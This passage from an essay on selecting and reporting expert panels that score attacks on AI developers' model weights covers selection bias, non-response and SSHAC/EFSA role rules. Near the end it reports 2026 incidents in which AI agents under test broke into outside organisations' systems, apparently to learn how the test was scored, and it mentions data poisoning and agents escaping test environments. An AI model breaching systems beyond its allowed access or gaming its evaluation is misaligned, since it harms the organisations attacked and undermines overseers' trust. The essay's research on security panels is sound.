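Inviting nobody from a vendor or a developer would avoid all these interests, but it would have excluded 20 of the 32 experts on RAND's panel and left the panel with no current knowledge of how a developer stores its weights. Six of the remaining 12 worked for governments, which want bigger security budgets and may prefer to keep their own methods secret. Another four had worked at AI companies earlier in their careers.

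The excluded people also hold evidence not available elsewhere. Bouwman and colleagues found that less than 1 per cent of either vendor's indicators appeared in any of the four free sources they compared. Maschmeyer and colleagues criticise vendors but describe vendor reports as by far the largest source of data on cyber conflict, and often the only one. The figures on how long spies go undetected also come from a vendor, Mandiant.

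The ransomware paper gives good reason to be suspicious of experts with commercial interests, but also a reason not to exclude them. Beaumont could dismiss it because he investigates break-ins for a living and knows what other investigators find. Gooding published her criticism on the website of Socket, a security vendor. A panel without such people would have had fewer members who could tell that the figure was wrong.

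Vendors can share some of what they know with a panel without having a vote, for example by presenting evidence and answering questions before the others rate the attacks. This would not suit every kind of knowledge. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals whose organisations paid for threat intelligence, and eight of them valued being able to question the vendor's analysts. One had a vendor analyst assigned to them half-time, who gradually learned what information they needed. An expert who only presents prepared evidence cannot correct a misunderstanding that arises later, while the others are deciding on a score.

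## Who agrees to take part

Organisers who want vendors, developers and intelligence officers on a panel have to find them and persuade them to take part. An expert's opinion affects a score only if the organisers know of the expert and invite them, the employer gives permission, and the expert accepts, stays to the end and chooses to rate the attack in question. Each step removes some experts, and they may think differently from those who remain.

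Differences between professions can add up over the stages of selection. Suppose that 100 defenders and 100 intelligence officers are qualified to judge candidate placement. The organisers know 60 of the defenders but only 20 of the officers, who rarely publish or speak at conferences. Employers then let 50 of those defenders and ten of those officers take part. If both professions are equally likely to accept and to stay, there will be about five defenders for every officer.

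| Step | Defenders | Intelligence officers | Officers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| On the invitation list | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Free to take part | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Willing | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| Present to the end | 20 | 4 | 17% |

Officers make up half of the 200 people but only a sixth of the 24 who finish, although they were as willing as the defenders. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the defenders put a crime syndicate's chance of success at 10 per cent and the officers put it at 50. All 200 people would average 30 per cent, a score of 2, but the 24 who finish would average 17 per cent, a score of 1. These numbers are invented, and a panel that lost mostly defenders would give too high an average.

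### Finding and inviting the experts

In its first interviews, RAND's 2024 team asked experts whom else it should talk to. Recruiting by referral suits this field because nobody keeps a public directory of people who have recruited spies, and an officer may trust an invitation more if it comes through a former colleague. The drawback is that people tend to recommend others like themselves.

Suppose the organisers start with ten defenders, each member recommends one new person, and 80 per cent of recommendations go to someone in the same profession. The first ten recommendations bring in eight defenders and two officers, and those ten recommend about seven defenders and three officers. The panel of 30 then includes about five officers. If the organisers had started with ten officers, it would include about 25. Each round of newcomers is closer to an even split, so the starting group's influence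 fades, but an expert panel is usually full long before the split is even.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, including cyberattacks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study between September and November 2025. To recruit experts, they emailed people from a database of conference attendees, published researchers and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also put a self-nomination form online and approached others through their own networks.

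These methods favour people with a public record. Of the 272 experts, 231 (85 per cent) had made at least three substantive contributions to work on AI governance and risk, such as papers or policy documents. Two years in a relevant job was enough to qualify, but a counterintelligence officer who has never published is unlikely to appear in such a database.

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email and nomination, and 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. The other 109 members of the MIT panel came through the form and the researchers' networks, where the researchers could not track how many people ignored the invitation. SaferAI had almost the same response rate for its larger panel, with nine of 43. RAND's 2024 team and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published no such figures, so readers can't tell whether RAND's 32 experts came from a list of 35 people or of 300.

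### Permission and willingness

Some experts need approval to take part. A developer's lawyers may forbid it, or a government agency may allow only retired staff to do so. If companies with weak security refuse more often, the panel will be mostly employees of well-protected ones and will overestimate how hard attacks are. Retired staff could rate attacks as too hard or too easy, because both the attackers' methods and the victims' defences may have improved since they left.

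Anonymity makes approval easier to get. If RAND's 2024 team interviewed everyone it thanked, 14 of its 32 experts preferred to remain unnamed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their workshop under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. A panel that required names would probably have lost people from the most secretive employers. Anonymous officials are still bound by secrecy rules, so some can give a rating but aren't free to explain it.

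Few people from governments or frontier AI companies joined the MIT panel. Among the 227 members whose type of employer the study lists, 102 (45 per cent) worked at universities, 12 (5 per cent) for governments and nine (4 per cent) for frontier AI companies. On RAND's 2024 panel, 19 per cent worked for governments and 44 per cent for frontier AI companies. RAND specifically sought these people, so the gap may come from whom the researchers approached as much as from who accepted.

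Taking part also takes time. A vendor's employee may attend a two-day workshop like that of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on full pay, while a self-employed tester loses two days' income. Contributing remotely, as half the participants in that study did, makes taking part easier. The six security professionals who answered a survey for *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) were unpaid, and the researchers found them through professional contacts. They took part out of professional interest, so people without that interest had little reason to reply. Authorship can also attract people. Many members of the MIT panel are among the paper's 188 authors, though this credit matters more to an academic than to an official who must stay anonymous.

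Refusals can remove a whole profession, as they did when no attacker in the Baltic Cyber Shield exercise returned the questionnaire.

People who volunteer to answer questions about a threat may also be more worried about it than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues warn of this for experts who nominate themselves. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), a survey of 54 experts, gives a similar warning about its own sample. Neither source measures the effect.

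Two surveys suggest that who chooses to take part could have a large effect on the answers. In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience of an event at Harvard University, collected before the event began. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, and the mean was 50.5 per cent. People who attend such an event have chosen to spend time on the subject, which probably explains part of the difference. But they also came from a different population, saw slightly different wording, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later.

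AI Impacts' figures also show why an average depends on who replies. A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave very high answers. Suppose 80 per cent of researchers would answer 5 per cent and the other 20 per cent would answer 60 per cent. The true mean is 16 per cent and the median is 5. If the worried minority are twice as likely to reply, they make up a third of respondents, and the mean rises to 23 per cent while the median stays at 5. RAND's scores were rough averages, so the same bias would have moved them too.

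Experts who fear powerful AI have a reason to join a study about protecting it, but they don't necessarily believe that attacks are easy. They may doubt, for example, that a criminal gang could bribe an engineer. Feasibility scores may be affected more by the absence of security engineers who consider state espionage far-fetched and decline because they think the study is a waste of time. If those engineers were right, their absence would make the scores too high.

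### Leaving before the end

Experts in a Delphi study have to return for several rounds. On the MIT panel, 214 of the 272 experts (79 per cent) completed all three. People who see that most of the group disagrees with them may be the most likely to leave. If 14 of 20 experts put an attack's chance of success at 10 per cent and six put it at 50 per cent, the average is 22 per cent, a score of 2. If three of the six leave after seeing the group's answers, the average of the remaining 17 is 17 per cent, a score of 1. The panel also appears to have moved towards a consensus, although nobody has changed their mind.

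People who drop out are easier to study than people who refuse to take part, because they have already answered once. If their first-round ratings were similar to everyone else's, losing them probably did little harm. Researchers can also publish how many people from each profession took part in each round. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a two-round Delphi study of 29 European AI experts, gives these counts. They show that the number of academics specialising in AI governance, law and ethics fell from eight in the first round to six in the second, a small loss to the panel but a quarter of that group.

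Making it easier for experts to stay in a study also affects the results. To save experts work, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the later rounds with each expert's earlier answers. This may have kept some people in the study, but an unchanged answer could mean either that the expert had reconsidered it and kept it or had clicked past it.

### Choosing what to rate

Even experts who stay to the end do not rate everything, and RAND encouraged its experts to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. In the first interviews, the interviewers did not always ask every question and gave priority to those that suited the person's expertise. Their idea of who knew about bribery, for example, influenced whose views on bribery they heard.

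Members of the MIT panel rated the severity of only those risks in which they claimed expertise. The number of raters ranged from 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially concerned about their own subject. Environmental harm may be an example. Its raters estimated a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. This was as high as the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. The 34 may know something that other experts don't, or they may have taken up the subject because it worried them.

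Another result from the same study, however, suggests that specialists do not always give the most alarming answers. All members, whatever their expertise, could also name the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in those answers but 20th when members who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. The two questions differed, though, and a risk can be worrying because it is common as well as because it is severe. A cleaner test would ask some experts, picked at random, to rate risks outside their own field.

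On a panel about theft, the effect of item choice depends on who objects to a draft score. An intelligence officer may think a 1 for candidate placement is too low but not object if secrecy rules prevent any explanation. A defender who thinks a 4 for stolen passwords is too high can cite public examples. If this happens often, objections will lower scores for ordinary hacking more readily than they raise scores for human intelligence.

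### Comparing early and late answers

Researchers who cannot question the people who never replied can compare early respondents with late ones instead. They record when each answer arrived and how many reminders it took. They assume that somebody who answers only after a third reminder resembles the people who never answer, so if late answers differ from early ones, the missing answers probably differ in the same direction.

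Suppose organisers invite 100 people and 20 answer, of whom 12 (60 per cent) call an attack feasible. Seven of the ten who replied to the first email say yes, and so do five of the ten who needed reminders. If the 80 who never replied would answer like those who needed reminders, 40 of them would say yes, and the share among all 100 would be 52 per cent.

Comparing early and late replies is weak evidence with so few experts, because two groups of ten drawn from people with the same mix of opinions would often differ by 20 points by chance. The comparison also relies on people failing to reply because they are busy or reluctant. An officer whose agency forbids participation may be neither, and will not answer however many reminders are sent. If the replies arrive over several weeks, news of a major theft could change opinions in the meantime, and the late group would then differ for a reason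 unrelated to reluctance.

Organisers can also compare willing people with reluctant ones by putting a single question to everyone who declines, or by telephoning a random sample of those who did not reply. They can offer payment to a random half of the people they invite. If payment brings in more people from the same professions and the two halves' average ratings differ, willingness is related to opinion. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so if the files record how each expert joined, anyone could compare those who nominated themselves with those who accepted an invitation. All these comparisons miss people who do not have permission to speak.

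### What the missing answers could change

The organisers can also calculate the range of possible results without assuming anything about the 80 missing answers. The share of yes answers among the 100 would be 12 per cent if all 80 were no and 92 per cent if all 80 were yes.

lowest share = response rate × share of yes answers = 0.2 × 60% = 12%

highest share = lowest share + non-response rate = 12% + 80% = 92%

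The gap between the two bounds always equals the non-response rate, so it is 80 points here however the 20 people answered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues may have used a five-point scale with equal bands for their yes-or-no answers. On that scale, the true score could be anything from 1 to 5. To narrow the range to 20 points, the width of one band, the organisers would need replies from 80 of the 100.

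A company cannot base a decision on a range this wide. The bounds allow for all 80 absentees agreeing with one another, although the 20 respondents split 12 to 8. They are more useful as a reminder that the figure of 60 per cent depends on the assumption that the absentees would have split the same way. They also apply only to the 100 people invited, not to experts the organisers had never heard of.

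Organisers usually know the profession of everyone they invited. Suppose the 100 were 50 defenders and 50 intelligence officers. Sixteen defenders replied, of whom eight said yes, and four officers replied, all of whom said yes. The officers make up half the list but only a fifth of the respondents. If the organisers give each profession the weight it had on the list, the estimate rises from 60 per cent to 75 per cent (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100%).

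Knowing the professions narrows the bounds only if the organisers also assume that people in the same profession tend to think alike, because otherwise all 46 missing officers could have said no. If the share of yes answers among the missing members of each profession is within 20 percentage points of the share among those who replied, then 30 to 70 per cent of the missing defenders and 80 to 100 per cent of the missing officers would have said yes. The share among all 100 people would then be between 59 and 82 per cent.

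That range is a third as wide as the first, but it depends on the 20-point assumption and on the answers of four officers. If one of the four had said no, the weighted estimate would have been 62.5 per cent instead of 75. The assumption is least safe when the reason experts don't answer also affects their opinions. The officers who know most about planting job candidates may work for agencies that forbid them to answer, and the four who were free to reply may know much less. Even so, the organisers would learn more by persuading four more officers to answer than four more defenders, because each officer's answer has four times the weight of a defender's in this estimate.

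## Rules for choosing and reporting a panel

Giving extra weight to answers from underrepresented professions can correct a lopsided panel only if somebody from each profession has answered. Organisers do better to decide which experts they need, and what each may do, before inviting anyone. The most detailed rules for this come from earthquake studies for American nuclear plants, and were developed after two studies disagreed.

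In the 1980s, two large studies estimated how severely earthquakes might shake nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Both relied on expert judgement, and their average results differed significantly. In the mid-1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute funded the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. The NRC published the recommendations in 1997 and has expanded them twice, most recently in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). Teams in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the method.

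### Separate roles

SSHAC studies separate the people who supply knowledge from the people who weigh it. A resource expert presents a set of data, explains its limits and draws no conclusion about the hazard. A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it against criticism, but has no say in how much weight it gets. The evaluators question both, produce the estimate, and explain in writing why they used or rejected each model. They must be willing to criticise even models they developed. If an evaluator keeps taking sides, the team leader has to remove them.

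One person can hold more than one role, as long as everyone knows when they switch. An evaluator might argue for their own model for an hour and then go back to judging. The NRC has found this useful because these evaluators have admitted weaknesses in their models and sometimes advised against using them.

RAND's experts did not have separate roles, so a developer's security chief could describe an attack, argue that it was dangerous and propose its score in the same conversation.

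SSHAC studies also have a review panel, usually of four to seven people, which follows the work from the start. The reviewers check whether the evaluators considered all the relevant views and justified their decisions, but they don't have to agree with the estimates. They also look at the list of invited resource experts and proponents and suggest other people to invite.

A conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify anyone from a SSHAC study. The NRC recommends that organisers document possible conflicts and that no single organisation dominate the evaluators. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, are stricter and keep people with a relevant conflict off their committees unless they decide the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it publicly.

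The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) also divides the organisers into three groups. Under its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), a working group defines the problem, a steering group chooses the experts and the method, and an elicitation group questions the experts. The steering group describes the expertise it needs before it selects anyone. The working group can judge the results independently because it did not produce them. In RAND's studies, by contrast, the same researchers wrote the list of attacks, consulted the experts, combined the answers and set the security levels.

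These rules about roles rest mainly on experience. The NRC drew its guidelines from a review of projects since 1997 and says no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the defensible range of views. The evidence is better for the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which follows the same sequence of private estimates, discussion and revised estimates that improved average accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

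Another NRC rule is meant to stop experts from steering towards a result they expect. If a plant's owner has already chosen a design that withstands a certain amount of shaking, evaluators may drift towards an estimate below that amount. The NRC therefore wants early results shown only on a relative scale. In RAND's table, the equivalent of the design limit is the 20 per cent threshold between scores of 1 and 2. Panel members could give percentages without seeing draft scores, and the organisers could work out the security levels after everyone had finished.

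### Where specialists matter most

Few people have recruited spies or tapped cables, so organisers have to decide which questions deserve these experts' time. In EFSA's procedure, the organisers first make a rough estimate of every quantity, with a best guess m and a margin s wide enough that they think the truth is at least twice as likely to lie within it as outside it. For each quantity, they then calculate the final result with m − s and with m + s, keeping everything else unchanged. The quantities that change the result most go to the expert panel.

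RAND scored bribery by a crime syndicate at 4. If the best guess for its chance of success is 70 per cent, with a margin of 15 points, the chance is between 55 and 85 per cent. The score could then be 3, 4 or 5, but the measures stay in SL3 in every case. If the best guess for candidate placement by a crime syndicate is 15 per cent, with a margin of 10 points, the chance is between 5 and 25 per cent. The score could then be 1, which puts the measures in SL4, or 2, which puts them in SL3. An intelligence officer's spare hour is therefore better spent on candidate placement, where a more precise estimate could settle which level the measures belong in.

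EFSA advises against picking the important questions by intuition, because people find it hard to judge both how uncertain a quantity is and how much it affects the result. Here, more precise estimates for bribery would not change the measures, even though its higher score makes it look like the more important question.

### A roster of 24 people

Suppose an organiser has 24 places and wants to cover RAND's nine categories of attack. Each category needs at least three competent raters, people who have carried out, investigated or defended against a real attack of that kind. The organiser asks each candidate to describe such a case in confidence, because self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy among security experts. Three raters are too few to compare professions, but enough to keep one person from setting a score alone.

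The table compares two invented rosters. For the planned roster, the organiser started with the categories that are hardest to fill and looked for people in each profession separately. For the other, the organiser started with contacts in corporate security and asked them whom else to invite. Each cell gives the number of competent raters on the planned roster, then the number on the roster recruited through contacts. A dash means neither roster has any.

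| Attack category | Offensive operators | Defenders | Intelligence officers | Insider-threat specialists | Vendors | Developers' staff | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People on the roster* | 6 / 5 | 5 / 10 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 24 / 24 |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 / 3 | 3 / 6 | – | – | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 10 / 13 |
| Misusing credentials | 3 / 3 | 4 / 8 | – | 1 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 12 / 17 |
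| Undermining access control | 2 / 2 | 2 / 4 | – | – | 1 / 1 | – | 5 / 7 |
| Bypassing access control | 2 / 2 | 3 / 6 | – | – | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 8 / 12 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | – | – | 1 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 6 / 7 |
| Unusual access, such as wiretaps | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 | – | – | – | 5 / 1 |
| Physical access | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 | – | – | – | 5 / 2 |
| Suppliers | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 0 | – | 1 / 1 | – | 5 / 5 |
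| Human intelligence | – | – | 4 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 10 / 2 |

The panel recruited through contacts has no intelligence officers. It has only one competent rater for unusual access, and two each for physical access and human intelligence. These three categories contain 25 of the 44 attack vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed. The four categories of ordinary hacking contain only ten vectors but have plenty of raters. Describing either panel as "24 security experts" would hide this difference.

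The planned roster has fewer raters for ordinary hacking, but this makes little difference. If the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 17 people on the contacts roster who can judge stolen credentials are equivalent to 2.9 independent judges, and the 12 on the planned roster are equivalent to 2.8.

The organiser also needs a rule for refusals. If defenders replace intelligence officers who decline, because defenders are easier to find, the planned roster gradually turns into the other one. Each replacement should therefore fill the same gap in the table, even if the search takes weeks longer.

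### Reporting one score in full

EFSA's definition of an elicitation requires the process to be "systematic, documented and reviewable" (Sahlin et al., 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). To review a panel's make-up, readers need to know how many people from each background the organisers invited, how many refused, how many rated each attack and what interests they declared. They also need the median rating from each background and the score recalculated without each group.

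The next table does this for one invented cell of RAND's grid, candidate placement by a crime syndicate. All ten raters come from the planned roster. Two work for vendors that investigate planted employees, and one runs hiring checks at an AI developer. The report should disclose both interests.

| Background | Invited | Joined the panel | Rated this attack | Estimates (per cent) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
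| Intelligence officers | 18 | 4 | 4 | 10, 25, 30, 45 | 27.5 |
| Insider-threat specialists | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5, 5, 10 | 5 |
| Vendors and developers' staff | 12 | 6 | 3 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |

The three groups' estimates add up to 110, 20 and 90. The organiser calculates the average of all ten and then leaves out one group at a time:

all ten raters = (110 + 20 + 90) / 10 = 22%, a score of 2

without the intelligence officers = (20 + 90) / 6 = 18.3%, a score of 1

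without the insider-threat specialists = (110 + 90) / 7 = 28.6%, a score of 2

without the vendors and developers' staff = (110 + 20) / 7 = 18.6%, a score of 1

The score falls from 2 to 1 if either the officers or the commercial group leaves the panel, and the measures then move from SL3 to SL4. A company that saw only the score of 2 would not know that its advice depended on who was on the panel. It would also miss the disagreement between the officers and the insider-threat specialists, whose medians are more than 20 points apart. The organiser could ask both groups what they had assumed. Perhaps the specialists were thinking of employees who turned dishonest after joining, and the officers of trained agents.

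Leaving out a group can also change a score by chance. Removing three of the ten raters at random would produce a score of 1 in 30 per cent of cases (36 of the 120 possible combinations). The drop without the vendors and developers' staff is therefore weak evidence that their interests influenced them. The same check is more informative across all 190 scores. If removing the officers changes 40 scores and removing the same number of raters at random changes 15 on average, the officers do see the attacks differently.

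### Presenting evidence or rating it

Under SSHAC rules, vendors and developers' staff could serve as resource experts and leave the rating to others. Excluding their votes would lower the average in the invented cell from 22 per cent to 18.6 per cent.

The three can still influence the result without voting. Suppose they present such striking cases that each of the other seven raters goes up by five percentage points. The average rises from 18.6 to 23.6 per cent, which is more than their votes would have added, and the published figures do not show the effect. The seven may have been right to change their minds, since the cases are evidence. The organiser can show how much the presentations mattered by asking the raters for estimates before and after them and publishing both averages. Another resource expert could also present cases in which an employer caught planted candidates early.

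On the planned roster, excluding the six from rating would also cut the number of raters for attacks specific to AI from six to two. The other eight categories would still have at least four raters each. The people who know most about AI-specific attacks mostly work for the companies that would have to pay for the defences.

If vendors and developers' staff disclose their interests before giving ratings, their opinions are on record, and readers can recalculate the score without them. But disclosure does not correct a biased estimate, and readers can only guess how much to discount it.

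Nobody appears to have compared the two arrangements on security questions, so the choice rests on argument. A sensible compromise is to let these experts present evidence and rate privately, but publish their ratings separately. Their ratings would count towards the main score only where fewer than three other people are competent to judge, and the report would mark those scores.

Developers' staff should also have a full vote on how much a measure would disrupt their work. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts in the 2026 study who stressed the need for strong security and those who stressed its high cost generally did not dispute each other's point. They disagreed mainly about whether the benefit justified the cost. If researchers ask about feasibility and cost separately, a dislike of slow data transfers is less likely to lower the feasibility score.

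### Secrecy, small groups and missing knowledge

So few people know how states steal secrets that an organiser may fail to find even three to rate a category. The best response is to publish no score for that category. Similarly, the NRC tells evaluators to leave out models they consider indefensible instead of giving them a small weight to look inclusive. Only a government can fill such a gap. An agency could put the same questions to staff with security clearances and publish the scores and the number of raters. Outsiders could not check these scores, but the raters would have relevant experience.

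Some experts may give a number but not their reasons. This breaks SSHAC rules, which require evaluators to justify their decisions in writing. A reviewer with a security clearance could hear the reasons in private and confirm only that they concern relevant cases. The organiser would mark the rating as unexplained and publish the score with and without it. In the invented cell, suppose the officer who said 45 per cent cannot explain why. Without that answer, the average is 175 / 9, or 19.4 per cent, and the score falls to 1. Readers should know that a single answer nobody can examine would then decide the security level.

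Publishing averages with and without a subgroup can expose individuals' answers, which could break a promise of anonymity like the one Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave their participants. From the figures above, a reader can calculate that the ten raters' estimates total 220 and that the six non-officers' estimates total 110. The four officers' estimates must therefore also total 110, an average of 27.5 per cent. If there were only one officer, the same subtraction would reveal that person's exact answer.

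Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the recalculated results only as scores from 1 to 5 and by merging any group of fewer than three people with another group. The table above merges vendors with developers' staff for this reason. Merging could hide bias, because vendors gain from high scores while developers lose from them, so their opposite biases could cancel out. An outside reviewer who makes the same promise of confidentiality could examine the full data and report whether this happens.

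A balanced roster can also give votes to people who know nothing about the question. Suppose the six operators and five defenders on the planned roster also rated candidate placement, and each guessed 10 per cent. The average of all 21 answers would be 330 / 21, or 15.7 per cent, and the eleven guesses would lower the score to 1. The remedy is to balance invitations across professions but let people rate only the categories they know, with "I cannot judge" as an accepted answer. Even experienced raters can be inaccurate, so test questions remain useful where the organiser can find suitable ones.

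### When the threats change

The NRC treats an earthquake study as a snapshot and expects its owners to check later whether they need to replace it, revise it or adapt it to a particular site. An unexpectedly large earthquake or the discovery of an unknown fault could force such a review. A panel on theft from AI developers needs similar triggers for reviewing both its scores and its membership.

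In one such event, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

Neither the six professional backgrounds nor RAND's attacker classes, which are based on an attacker's people, time and money, fit events involving AI agents well. An agent inside a developer's network may already have legitimate access, as an insider does, but fear of prison does not restrain it. A former intelligence officer has no special knowledge of what an agent will do when a barrier blocks its task.

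Brass-Gershovich and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. Their analysis of their May 2025 workshop included codes for AI systems that take data out of a company through unintended behaviour and for attacks that use autonomous agents. Their list of attacks also covers coding assistants that reveal restricted information to staff without permission, and training data that attackers poison to make a model leak secrets later. But the list has no separate entry for an AI system that takes secrets out of the company without an attacker's involvement.

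A new panel would need at least three people who study agent behaviour, for example by testing what agents do when they meet an obstacle or investigating escapes from test environments. Many such researchers work for AI developers, so at least some of those chosen should come from independent evaluators or government institutes. The organiser could make room for them on the planned roster by replacing three people whose only competences are running unauthorised code, misusing credentials and bypassing access control. Those categories would still have at least seven, nine and five raters respectively.

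When a panel's members change, its scores may change even if the threat has not. Some original members should therefore rate the attacks again alongside the new ones. Even the same people change their answers over time, as the repeated ratings of software flaws showed. The organiser can therefore include a few attacks that have probably not changed, such as an armed break-in, and check whether their scores have moved.
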